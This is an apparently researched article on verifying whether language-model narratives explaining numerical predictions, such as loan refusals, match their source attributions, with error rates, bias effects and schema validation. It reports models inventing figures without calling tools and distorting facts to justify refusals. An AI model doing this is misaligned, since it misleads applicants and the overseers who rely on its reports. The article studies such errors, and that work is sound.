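# Checking whether a language model's explanation of a prediction matches the data

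## What does it mean for an explanation of a prediction to be accurate?

Banks, employers and schools use statistical models to estimate, for example, the risk that a borrower will default, an employee will leave or a student will fail. The model returns a number, but the person it concerns usually wants a reason. In some systems, a program now calculates how much each input contributed to the number, and a large language model turns the result into a few sentences.

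The language model can make mistakes in this last step, such as copying a figure wrongly or writing that something raised a risk when it lowered it. Some language models make these mistakes more often than others. Since the numbers exist before the prose does, other software can compare the two. The prediction model is the numerical model, whether it classifies cases, forecasts a quantity or detects anomalies. The narrative is the prose that the language model writes. The source record is everything the language model receives about one case (the prediction, the input values and any figures on how much each input mattered). A narrative is faithful if nothing in it contradicts the source record, and a grounding check is any test of whether the record supports the narrative's statements.

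### Why organisations want prose

Most people cannot do much with a table of contributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that a loan applicant cannot be expected to know what "+0.135" means beside the name of an input. Explaining the prediction in a written narrative seems to help. In experiments reported in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models*, by Martens and colleagues, over 90% of the general audience found such narratives convincing. Readers also summarised the model's decisions more accurately with a narrative than with the contribution figures alone.

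The law gives organisations another motive. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as currently given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring and many uses in education and employment. The article does not require organisations to use a language model to produce the explanation, so a lender could try to comply with a standard letter.

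Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but has no practical effect yet. The amending regulation of 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, for uses such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Until then no lender's model counts as high-risk, so no borrower can invoke the article against one. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to national delegations on the proposal for that amendment, had predicted this result. Many older systems will stay outside the Act even after December 2027, because the amended Article 111, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, brings a high-risk system already on the market under the Act only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right, which overshadows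 the new one, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc.

### How a prediction becomes a paragraph

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the whole sequence on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that an applicant was a bad credit risk. They then computed how much each input had contributed to the estimate and picked the three that contributed most in either direction.

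The prompt to the language model described the dataset and explained what the contribution figures meant. It listed the applicant's values beside the averages among accepted applicants, and gave the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal and the top three contributions. It ended with instructions for writing the text. One of the resulting narratives explains a refusal at 70% risk. The applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and had a checking balance of between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks. The credit history had counted in the applicant's favour.

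A figure for how much one input raised or lowered a prediction is an attribution. The most widely used attribution is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. Their method starts from a base value, which is the prediction one would expect for a case while knowing none of its inputs. Revealing the inputs one at a time moves the expected prediction from the base value to the model's actual output, and each input gets the credit for the movement that occurs when it comes in. For a case with $M$ inputs, the base value $\phi_0$ and the SHAP values $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ add up to the prediction $f(x)$:

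$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

This property is additivity. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy", which can mislead because the equation guarantees only that the sum is correct.

The size of each movement depends on what one already knows. A long loan may look worse for an applicant with little in the bank than for one with savings, so the credit that goes to loan length would change with the order in which the inputs come in. The method therefore goes through every possible order and averages the results:

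$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that come in before input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive split in which the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, missing inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

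### A loan, explained well and badly

An invented loan application, loosely modelled on the German Credit applicant, shows the arithmetic. The prediction model uses only three inputs to estimate the risk that the borrower will not repay, and its base value is a risk of 0.20.

| Input | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months (average 18) | +0.12 |
| Checking balance | low | +0.06 |
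| Credit history | good | −0.03 |

The predicted risk is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.35.

The +0.12 could be an average of two effects. Suppose that learning the loan length raises the expected risk by 0.10 when the balance is unknown and by 0.14 when the balance is already known to be low, and that knowing the credit history changes neither figure. The three inputs can be added in six orders. Loan length comes before the balance in three of them and after it in the other three, so its average effect is +0.12. This figure compares the expected risk with and without knowledge of the loan length. It is not a forecast of what the model would return for the same applicant with a shorter loan, so the record would not support a narrative that gave a risk of 23% for an 18-month loan.

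This narrative is faithful:

> The model estimates a 35% risk that this loan will not be repaid, compared with a base risk of 20%. The loan's length, 48 months against an average of 18, raised the estimate most. A low checking balance raised it further. A good credit history lowered it slightly.

And this one is faulty:

> The model estimates a 35% risk that this loan will not be repaid, compared with a base risk of 20%. The main reason is the low checking balance. The 36-month term, twice the average, raised the risk further, as did the applicant's credit history.

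The second text has the right prediction and base value and reads as smoothly as the first, but it contains three errors. The loan length is wrong (a value error), the credit history has the wrong direction (a sign error), and the checking balance is ranked first, above a factor that weighed twice as much (a rank error). The phrase "twice the average" is correct arithmetic applied to the wrong figure. An applicant who believed this text might try to build up the balance and defend a credit history that had in fact helped, without ever considering the length of the loan.

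The sign of a contribution also depends on which outcome it refers to. A feature that adds 0.12 to the risk of default reduces the chance of repayment by 0.12, so "a positive contribution" could mean that the feature makes default more likely or that it makes repayment more likely. To avoid this ambiguity, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave the language model the SHAP values for only one of the two outcomes and instructed it to phrase every contribution relative to that outcome.

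Real source records are rarely as complete as the one in the loan case. The German Credit forest had 17 inputs, but the prompt contained SHAP values for only three. Those three values do not in general add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction, so nobody could check the sum from the prompt. A narrative that presented the three inputs as the whole reason for the estimate would claim more than the information in the prompt supported.

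### Prose, attributions and prediction

Someone who asks whether the faithful loan narrative is correct may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does the prose match the attributions and the other figures in the source record?
- Do the attributions match the way the prediction model behaves?
- Is the prediction right?

A grounding check tests only whether the prose matches the record. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they generally assume the SHAP table is correct and measure the narrative against it. Under that assumption, a narrative that is faithful to the table is also faithful to the prediction model, but if the table is wrong, the narrative repeats its errors and the check will not detect them.

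The assumption is substantial. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind them, and different methods often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently. The prediction itself may also be wrong. On German Credit, the random forest of Van den Bulck and colleagues classified 76% of its test cases correctly, and a language model could write a perfectly faithful narrative about any of the remaining 24%. In the invented case, the narrative would be just as faithful if the borrower repaid every instalment, and one repaid loan would not refute an estimate of 35%.

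The prose is still worth treating separately because it is by far the easiest of the three to check. The text and the figures are in the same system, so software can compare them for every case before anyone reads the narrative. To test the attributions, someone has to go back to the prediction model and establish what a correct attribution would be. Testing the prediction requires waiting to see whether the borrower repays, and a lender who refuses the loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it.

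The term "faithfulness" can be confusing, because researchers in explainable AI often use it for the match between an explanation and the inner workings of the prediction model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention this wider sense, then adopt a narrower one, in which a narrative is faithful if it matches the record.

### Accuracy, completeness and plausibility

A narrative is accurate to the extent that its contents agree with the source record. It is complete if it covers everything it should, and plausible if readers find it convincing. A narrative can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, "A good credit history lowered the estimate slightly" is an accurate account of the invented loan, but it is incomplete because it omits both of the factors that raised the risk.

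A test of accuracy alone favors short and evasive text, since a narrative that makes no claims cannot contradict anything. Van den Bulck and colleagues score the coverage of inputs separately from faithfulness, and Cedro and Martens (2026) also list accuracy and completeness as distinct criteria in their survey of evaluation methods, *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*. To measure completeness, someone must also decide how many inputs a narrative has to mention, because the record doesn't determine that number. The usual choice is to require the few inputs with the largest attributions. Van den Bulck and colleagues use three, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use four. With a threshold of three, a German Credit narrative can count as complete while omitting 14 of the forest's 17 inputs.

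The figure of over 90% in *Tell Me a Story!* measures plausibility, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues observe that user surveys in this field have measured which explanations people prefer, not whether the narratives were faithful. The faulty loan narrative would probably do well in such a survey, because people expect a lender to worry about a low bank balance. A faithful narrative can also be implausible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues imagine a SHAP table that misleadingly suggests that exercise goes with poor health. A faithful narrative of that table would have to repeat the suggestion, and readers would be right to find it odd.

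Some sentences in a narrative can't be checked against the record. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their language model to suggest briefly why each input might have had its effect, and they call the resulting statements assumptions. In their example, which explains a prediction about a football award, a team's many fouls lowered its chances "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". A reader can check the fouls and the direction of their effect against the source record, but the record has nothing on what people appreciate in football. In the loan case, "a longer loan leaves more time for things to go wrong" would likewise be a reasonable assumption that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

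Such additions do much to make the text a narrative. Cedro and Martens distinguish a description, which lists the inputs with their SHAP values, from a narrative, which connects them into a story that explains the prediction. Their sample description of a credit decision mostly restates the table in sentences. In their sample narrative of the same decision, the model begins with the requested amount ("It starts by looking at"), and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. SHAP values are averages over every order of the inputs, so the record contains no starting point or sequence. Most readers will not take "It starts by" literally. A grounding check that rejects only contradictions could accept the phrase, but one that requires support for every statement would have to reject both it and the remark about football.

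## What do language models get wrong when they explain numbers?

The faulty loan narrative is invented, but its three errors (a wrong value, a reversed direction and a wrong order of importance) all occur in practice, sometimes in the same text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative about a school pupil that contains all three. The narrative gives the pupil's score for going out as 5 when the record has 4, reverses the effect of weekend drinking, and swaps the importance ranks of going out and past failed classes.

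A narrative can also name an input that played no part, leave out one that mattered, or describe the risk in words that do not fit the number. On the invented loan, the six errors would look like this:

| Error | What the narrative states | What the source record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The 36-month term raised the risk" | A term of 48 months |
| Reversed direction | "The credit history raised the risk" | Credit history: −0.03 |
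| Wrong order of importance | "The main reason is the low balance" | Loan length: +0.12; balance: +0.06 |
| Invented input | "The applicant's age also counted" | Nothing about age |
| Omitted input | Only the balance and the credit history | Loan length has the largest SHAP value |
| Wrong severity | "The loan carries only a slight risk" | A risk of 35%, against a base of 20% |

Omissions and severity wording are harder to judge than other errors. A narrative that omits something is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, and whether 35% is a "slight" risk depends on the scale. "Slight" would clearly be wrong if the lender's record labelled every risk above 30% as high. With only the base value for comparison, it is misleading at best.

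### One narrative with most of the errors

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) audited a credit narrative that went wrong in several of these ways. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The prediction model estimated a 94% risk of default. Pratama and Tseng then gave phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the applicant's profile and the four inputs with the largest attributions, along with the sign of each attribution.

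Loan size was the main reason for the score, with an attribution nearly three times the next largest, but phi-2's narrative never mentioned it. Instead, phi-2 attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans. Of these, only home ownership had raised the risk. Age was not among the four inputs listed, so phi-2 made up the direction of its effect. The narrative did get the overall level of risk right, and Pratama and Tseng think it would pass a casual review. They also say that one case cannot establish how often this happens.

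### Error rates for five language models

The most detailed rates come from the November 2026 study by Van den Bulck and colleagues. They used German Credit and three other public datasets: a survey of employees at private companies in Saudi Arabia, the records of pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, and a long-running study of law students and the bar exam. From each dataset they picked 100 people whose predicted risk was above the threshold. Except for credit, the decisions based on these predictions were hypothetical: refusing promotion to employees likely to leave, giving remedial classes to pupils likely to fail, and rejecting people from law school.

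Five language models each wrote a narrative of up to 250 words about every case, covering the top three inputs. Another language model extracted the claims so that code could compare them with the record. The table gives the percentage of input values, directions and importance ranks that each model stated correctly, with the directions also broken down by dataset.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, credit | Sign, employees | Sign, pupils | Sign, law |
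|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 |

Every model copied at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset, and nearly every narrative stated the predicted probability correctly. The models differed much more in how often they got the direction of an input's effect wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake for about one direction in 70, and GPT-4o mini for more than one in four. Each narrative covered three inputs, so GPT-4o mini reversed close to one direction per narrative on average.

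Even the best models made a fair number of rank errors. Across all five models, 82% of these errors came from naming the right three inputs in the wrong order. Swapping two inputs puts both in the wrong position, so if all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rank errors were swaps, about 11% of its narratives would contain one. A swap does little harm when the two inputs have almost equal attributions, but it matters more in a case like the invented loan, where the main factor weighed twice as much as the next. The accuracy figure counts both kinds of swap equally.

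Van den Bulck and colleagues observe that more expensive models tended to give more faithful explanations, with the two most expensive doing much better than the rest on direction and rank. A newer model is not necessarily better. Ministral 14B's version date is eight months later than GPT-4.1's, but it reversed about four times as many directions.

### When favourable inputs become reasons for refusal

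In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B made this error on between 51% and 59% of all favourable inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3%. So in the invented loan, the two small models would be about as likely as not to list the good credit history as a reason for refusal.

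Everyone in the study had received an unfavourable decision. Narratives about approvals might make the opposite error and present weaknesses as strengths, but the study did not test this.

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the narratives behind the errors and identified two mechanisms. In one, the language model's prior associations with an input override the attribution. On German Credit, the prediction model treated three bad-sounding inputs as favourable: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history in the category "critical". These account for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

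The prompt's figures for approved applicants were enough to make sense of such an input. Claude Sonnet 4.6's narrative about the applicant who wanted 48 months to repay included the fact that over 40% of approved applicants had the same "critical" history.

In the employee data, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The prediction model did not follow that pattern, though it may well hold for employees in general.

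An expectation about people in general is a poor guide to a single prediction. Pratama and Tseng built a credit model and computed SHAP values for 100 applicants. Income pushed the estimate in its more common direction for only 53 of them. Pratama and Tseng think some of this variation is legitimate, because the same income can mean something different when the loan is large. A language model that always said income pushed the estimate in the same direction would be wrong for almost half of these applicants.

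### The 2024 experiment with inverted attributions

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already provoked this kind of error deliberately in 2024. They asked four leading models of the time to explain 60 cases from three datasets (football awards, German Credit and school pupils): GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. Given the true SHAP tables, the models stated between 96% and nearly 100% of the directions correctly. This was roughly as accurate as the researchers themselves, who got about 97% right when they wrote narratives for the same cases by hand.

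The researchers then falsified the tables by flipping the sign of every attribution and reversing the order of importance, while leaving the input values alone. As a result, scoring five goals absurdly reduced a team's chance of the man-of-the-match award. The language models wrote their narratives from the false tables, but the researchers compared those narratives with the true tables.

A model that followed a false table faithfully would get almost every direction wrong by this measure. At the usual error rate, about 4% of directions would match the true table by accident. The actual share was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and the run. In the loan example, the language model would receive a table in which the 48-month term lowered the risk, but in a sizeable minority of cases it would write that the term had raised it.

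This result suggests that what the model learned in training about goals, grades and loans can override the data in the prompt. The true and false tables came with the same instructions but differed in whether they made sense. An ordinary copying error should be about as likely with either.

The other measurements support this interpretation. The models stated the untouched input values as accurately as before, and they mostly followed the false order of importance, with only about 1% to 6% of positions matching the true order. So they had not ignored the table. They departed from it mainly on direction, which is much easier to guess from general knowledge than which of four inputs mattered most to one prediction.

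In the pupil data, the models restored the true direction most often for the number of classes a pupil had failed. This also fits, because it is hard to think of why failing more classes would help someone pass.

Because a direction has only two possible values, any departure from a false sign counts as having "restored the expected direction", whatever caused it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues caution that the direction of the corrections was largely fixed in advance. The evidence for prior belief is therefore how often the models departed from the table and for which inputs. GPT-4o mini made the same reversal 37 times in the 2026 employee data, where the attributions were genuine, so confusion over an absurd table cannot explain those cases.

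### When no listed input supports the decision

The other mechanism that Van den Bulck and colleagues describe is that language models distort the facts to justify the decision. They are most prone to this when the record offers no reason for the decision. In a third of the pupils' cases, all three top inputs had pushed the prediction towards passing.

An applicant can easily be refused even when every input is favourable, because the decision depends on a threshold and not on the base value. Suppose the lender in the loan case refused everyone with a risk above 10%. An applicant whose inputs all helped, lowering the estimate from 20% to 14%, would still be refused. A faithful narrative would have to include both the fact that every input counted in the applicant's favour and the fact that the threshold was strict. The actual threshold for the pupils was a 10% risk of failing.

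Mistral Large and Ministral 14B tended to describe favourable inputs as risks. They wrote sentences such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to pupils who had never failed a class.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the input value as well. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", and added that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". The prompt had listed the false value for comparison, as the most common one among accepted employees. The equivalent in the loan case would be a narrative that gave the term as 18 months, a figure the record lists for other people, and then found fault with it.

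The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for prior belief, because it comes from reading the faulty narratives. To test the mechanism directly, researchers could give a language model the same attributions twice, once with a refusal and once with an approval, and check whether the reversals change with the decision.

Pratama and Tseng blame phi-2's reversals partly on prior beliefs, such as that high income is good and that lending to new ventures is risky. This could explain why phi-2 counted the venture against the applicant, but it cannot explain the income error. The applicant's income had lowered the risk, as the belief about high income would predict, yet phi-2 listed it as a reason for the high score. Both errors would make sense if phi-2 was justifying the 94% risk with whatever was in the profile.

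### Why women and younger employees got worse explanations

Neither mechanism requires the language model to treat groups differently. The errors occur with particular input values, and some groups have those values more often. Among the Saudi employees in the sample, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. The share was 69% among employees aged 21 to 30 and 16% among older employees. Because GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of this value, it got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. It did so for 34% of the younger employees and 67% of the older ones.

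Van den Bulck and colleagues could test the effect of stated age separately from the rest of the profile, because the prompt to the language model included age and gender but the prediction model had not used them. When they changed only the stated age of younger employees to that of older ones, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the top input hardly moved, from 34% to 32%. Its accuracy was about twice as high for employees who really were older, so the gap came from the work history in the profile rather than the stated age.

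A lender or employer therefore cannot fix the problem by removing age and gender from the prompt. Without these attributes, GPT-4o mini substituted the false value about job offers more often, in 20 of 38 cases compared with 6 when the prompt included them. Its value accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21 to 30. The study gives no reason for these changes.

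Similar gaps appeared elsewhere between different groups. Pupils in poor health were more likely than healthier pupils to have three favourable top inputs (44% against 25%), so they received more of the invented weaknesses. On German Credit, GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main factor regardless of the attributions. The checking account was more often the main factor for men, so the model identified the top input correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. But when the prompt left out the protected attributes, the same model ranked the inputs less accurately for credit applicants aged 30 and over than for younger ones.

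The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, mainly because these models made so few errors. Both models did show differences in coverage or tone.

### Misread charts, missing figures and understated severity

A model can also get directions wrong because of how the data are presented. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues used a GPT model to answer questions about loan and diabetes predictions. Their prompts described a bar chart of SHAP values whose axis they had flipped, so that positive bars pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes read the chart in the usual way, with blue bars as negative. Misreading an axis can reverse every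 direction in a narrative, including those that could be guessed correctly from common sense.

AI experts gave the model's SHAP explanations 2.35 out of 5 for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for sentences from a template. The comparison covered only five explanations, and the chart failed to appear for some participants, so the exact scores should be treated with caution. Lay participants still preferred the language model's answers to the template's.

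A language model may also state a figure when the record contains none. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about connecting power plants and large consumers to the electricity grid. Its language model is supposed to get figures from simulation tools. When asked during development for the maximum load at one point in a test network, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling the tool that calculates this limit. The answer was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

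This is an anecdote, and Shamseldein could not reproduce the problem in a later test. With two of the system's safeguards switched off, DeepSeek-R1 answered eight capacity questions and called the tool every time. But eight questions are too few to show that the model rarely makes up answers. A model that made up one answer in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of making up none in eight questions.

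Severity errors are easier to count. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested a system in which a small prediction model monitors simulated jet engine sensor data. When the readings look abnormal, the system requests a diagnosis from the language model MiniMax-M2.5. A program scored 1,600 of these diagnoses, giving a quarter point each for citing at least two numbers, naming key indicators, stating a severity that fitted the anomaly score, and including a valid confidence value.

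Only 113 diagnoses scored below 0.75. Of these 113, 99 rated the problem low or medium in severity although the anomaly score was above 2.0, and 97 lacked the required numbers, so at least 83 had both faults. The 99 severity errors amount to 6% of all diagnoses, but the true share may be higher, because a diagnosis with the wrong severity could still score 0.75 by meeting the other three conditions, and about 600 diagnoses scored exactly 0.75. Wang also singles out 20 cases as safety-critical because they combined an anomaly score above 2.0 with a low or medium severity, but that description fits all 99.

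### The models behind the figures

No published study seems to have measured these error rates on the strongest models of late 2026. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated their narratives in October 2026, but they used GPT-4o mini from July 2024, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and two Mistral models from December 2025. A study by He and Martens on how well feedback can repair faulty narratives used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models.

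Stronger models will probably make fewer of these errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already far ahead of the small ones. But a bank or a school won't necessarily use the strongest model. Generating a narrative requires giving the model personal data, and Van den Bulck and colleagues note that some institutions may prefer to run a small model on their own computers rather than send applicants' profiles to an outside company. For them, the 76% sign accuracy of the open-weight Ministral 14B is a more realistic guide than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 98.6%.

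## What does validating the structure of the answer establish?

Many systems validate the structure of a reply first, because software has to be able to read the reply before it can look for errors of content, such as reversed directions and invented inputs. Structural validation checks that the reply has the required fields, that each field holds the right type of data, and that values and lengths stay within set limits.

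For this test, the prompt usually asks the language model to reply in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A schema is a machine-readable set of rules for those fields. Suppose the lender in the invented loan case refuses every application with a risk above 30%, so that this applicant, at 35%, gets a refusal. A schema for the explanation could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
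  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["decision", "factors", "explanation"],
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"const": "refused"},
    "factors": {
      "type": "array", "minItems": 3, "maxItems": 3,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "additionalProperties": false,
        "required": ["input", "direction"],
        "properties": {
          "input": {"enum": ["loan length", "checking balance", "credit history"]},
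          "direction": {"enum": ["raised", "lowered"]}
        }
      }
    },
    "explanation": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 400}
  }
}
```

The keyword "const" allows only one value, and "enum" allows any value from a list. The schema also requires exactly three factors and limits the explanation to 400 characters.

### From parsing to length limits

A validation program can apply the schema in this order:

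1. It parses the reply, which means converting the text into data. One missing bracket is enough to make this fail.
2. It looks for the required fields and, in this schema, rejects any extra ones.
3. It checks the type of each field, for example that "factors" is a list and "explanation" is text.
4. It compares the restricted fields with their permitted values.
5. It measures the text against the length limit.

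Programmers can add rules that involve several fields, for example that a stated number of items must equal the number listed. JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas, cannot express that rule, so programmers have to write it in separate code.

This reply passes all five steps:

```json
{
  "decision": "refused",
  "factors": [
    {"input": "loan length", "direction": "raised"},
    {"input": "checking balance", "direction": "raised"},
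    {"input": "credit history", "direction": "raised"}
  ],
  "explanation": "The length of the loan, the low checking balance and the applicant's credit history all raised the risk."
}
```

The credit history had lowered the risk by 0.03. The reply gives the wrong direction in both the field and the prose. But the schema allows both "raised" and "lowered" for every input and contains no SHAP values, so the program reports no error.

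A faithful reply can also fail validation. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) validated 3,997 replies from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 1,126 failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of these failures. The other eight models had failure rates between 3.5% and 21.4%.

In 60% of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in the markers that display text as code, which a strict parser cannot read. Removing the markers repaired only 48% of these replies. The rest had a second fault, usually a text that was too long. Verma's program sent each error message back to the model so it could retry, but the message for a wrapped reply included only the parsing problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up all four attempts on 24 tasks, and all 24 ended with a text over its length limit. Verma suggests removing the markers before composing the error message, but did not test whether this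 helps.

Some of these failures were due more to the schema's length limit than to faults in the reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several answers of 417 to 500 characters where the schema allowed 400. When Verma validated the same replies against looser limits, the model's failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A faithful loan narrative of 420 characters would fail the schema above.

### Blocking invalid text as the model writes

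Validation after generation finds a malformed reply once it exists. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others until they again add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

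$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V_C$ is the set of tokens the schema allows next, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model had given those tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for allowed tokens and zero for all others.

Suppose each word is one token and the model is about to generate the direction for credit history. It gives "raised" a probability of 0.5, "lowered" 0.3, and everything else 0.2. The schema allows only the first two, so $Z_t$ is 0.8 and their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. Both the correct word and the wrong one are now more likely, but the ratio between them has not changed. If the wrong direction was more likely than the right one without the schema, it still is with the schema.

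Constrained decoding requires control over the token probabilities. *Prove What You Can* (2026) points out that customers of hosted models do not have this control, although several providers enforce a JSON schema themselves. The alternative is to validate the reply and ask again if it fails. Such failures may be rare. In that paper's experiments, only 34 of 4,085 replies needed a second request.

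### What a good schema can guarantee

The loan schema would accept a reply that listed the loan length three times. A better design gives each input its own required field, so the model can't leave an input out of the fields, repeat one, or add a field for the applicant's age.

The program that prepares the schema also has the source record, so it can write a new schema for each case. The loan schema already does this for the decision by permitting only the value "refused", so a valid reply cannot contradict the prediction model in that field. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) applied the same rule to industrial alarms, where the stated cause had to match the one that detection software had found.

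The program could restrict the directions in the same way, permitting only "lowered" for the credit history. The field would then always be right, but ordinary code could fill it in without the language model.

Validating the structure doesn't check what the explanation says. A reply could have "refused" in the decision field and "we are pleased to approve your loan" in the explanation, and it would still be valid. This validation doesn't protect an applicant who sees only the explanation. A lender can avoid part of the problem by displaying the decision directly from the prediction model and using the language model only for the reasons. A schema can limit the length of the explanation or the characters in it, but a schema that specified the sentences would turn the explanation into a template.

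### Valid replies with wrong content

Several benchmarks have measured how often valid replies are also correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models short texts, a question about each and a schema for the answer. The best model on 5,000 text questions, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right, although 97.2% of its replies were valid. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's replies (99.97%) were valid, but it got 82.5% of the values right, and fewer than half of its replies were right in every field.

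Some of the gap is a matter of wording, because the strict scoring gave no credit to a model that wrote "United States" where the reference answer had "American". Other errors were real. For example, a model returned "25 to 35" as the target market for a product when the age range in the meeting transcript was 15 to 35.

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON. Li ran each model twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it. An order counted as correct only if the items, quantities, sizes, changes and dietary restrictions were all right and the model had correctly accepted, questioned or rejected it. An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted but should not have, for example because of an allergy or an item missing from the menu.

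| Model | Valid, prompt only (%) | Valid, enforced (%) | Correct, prompt only (%) | Correct, enforced (%) | Unsafe acceptances, enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 100.0 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

When the schema is enforced, all four models have the same validity, so validity doesn't help in deciding which one to trust. Gemma 2 accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Qwen3 accepted a burger with pineapple, which was not on the menu. A schema that listed the permitted extras would have blocked the pineapple, but the model might then have picked another extra instead of asking the customer, which was the correct response.

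### Do strict formats make the content worse?

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

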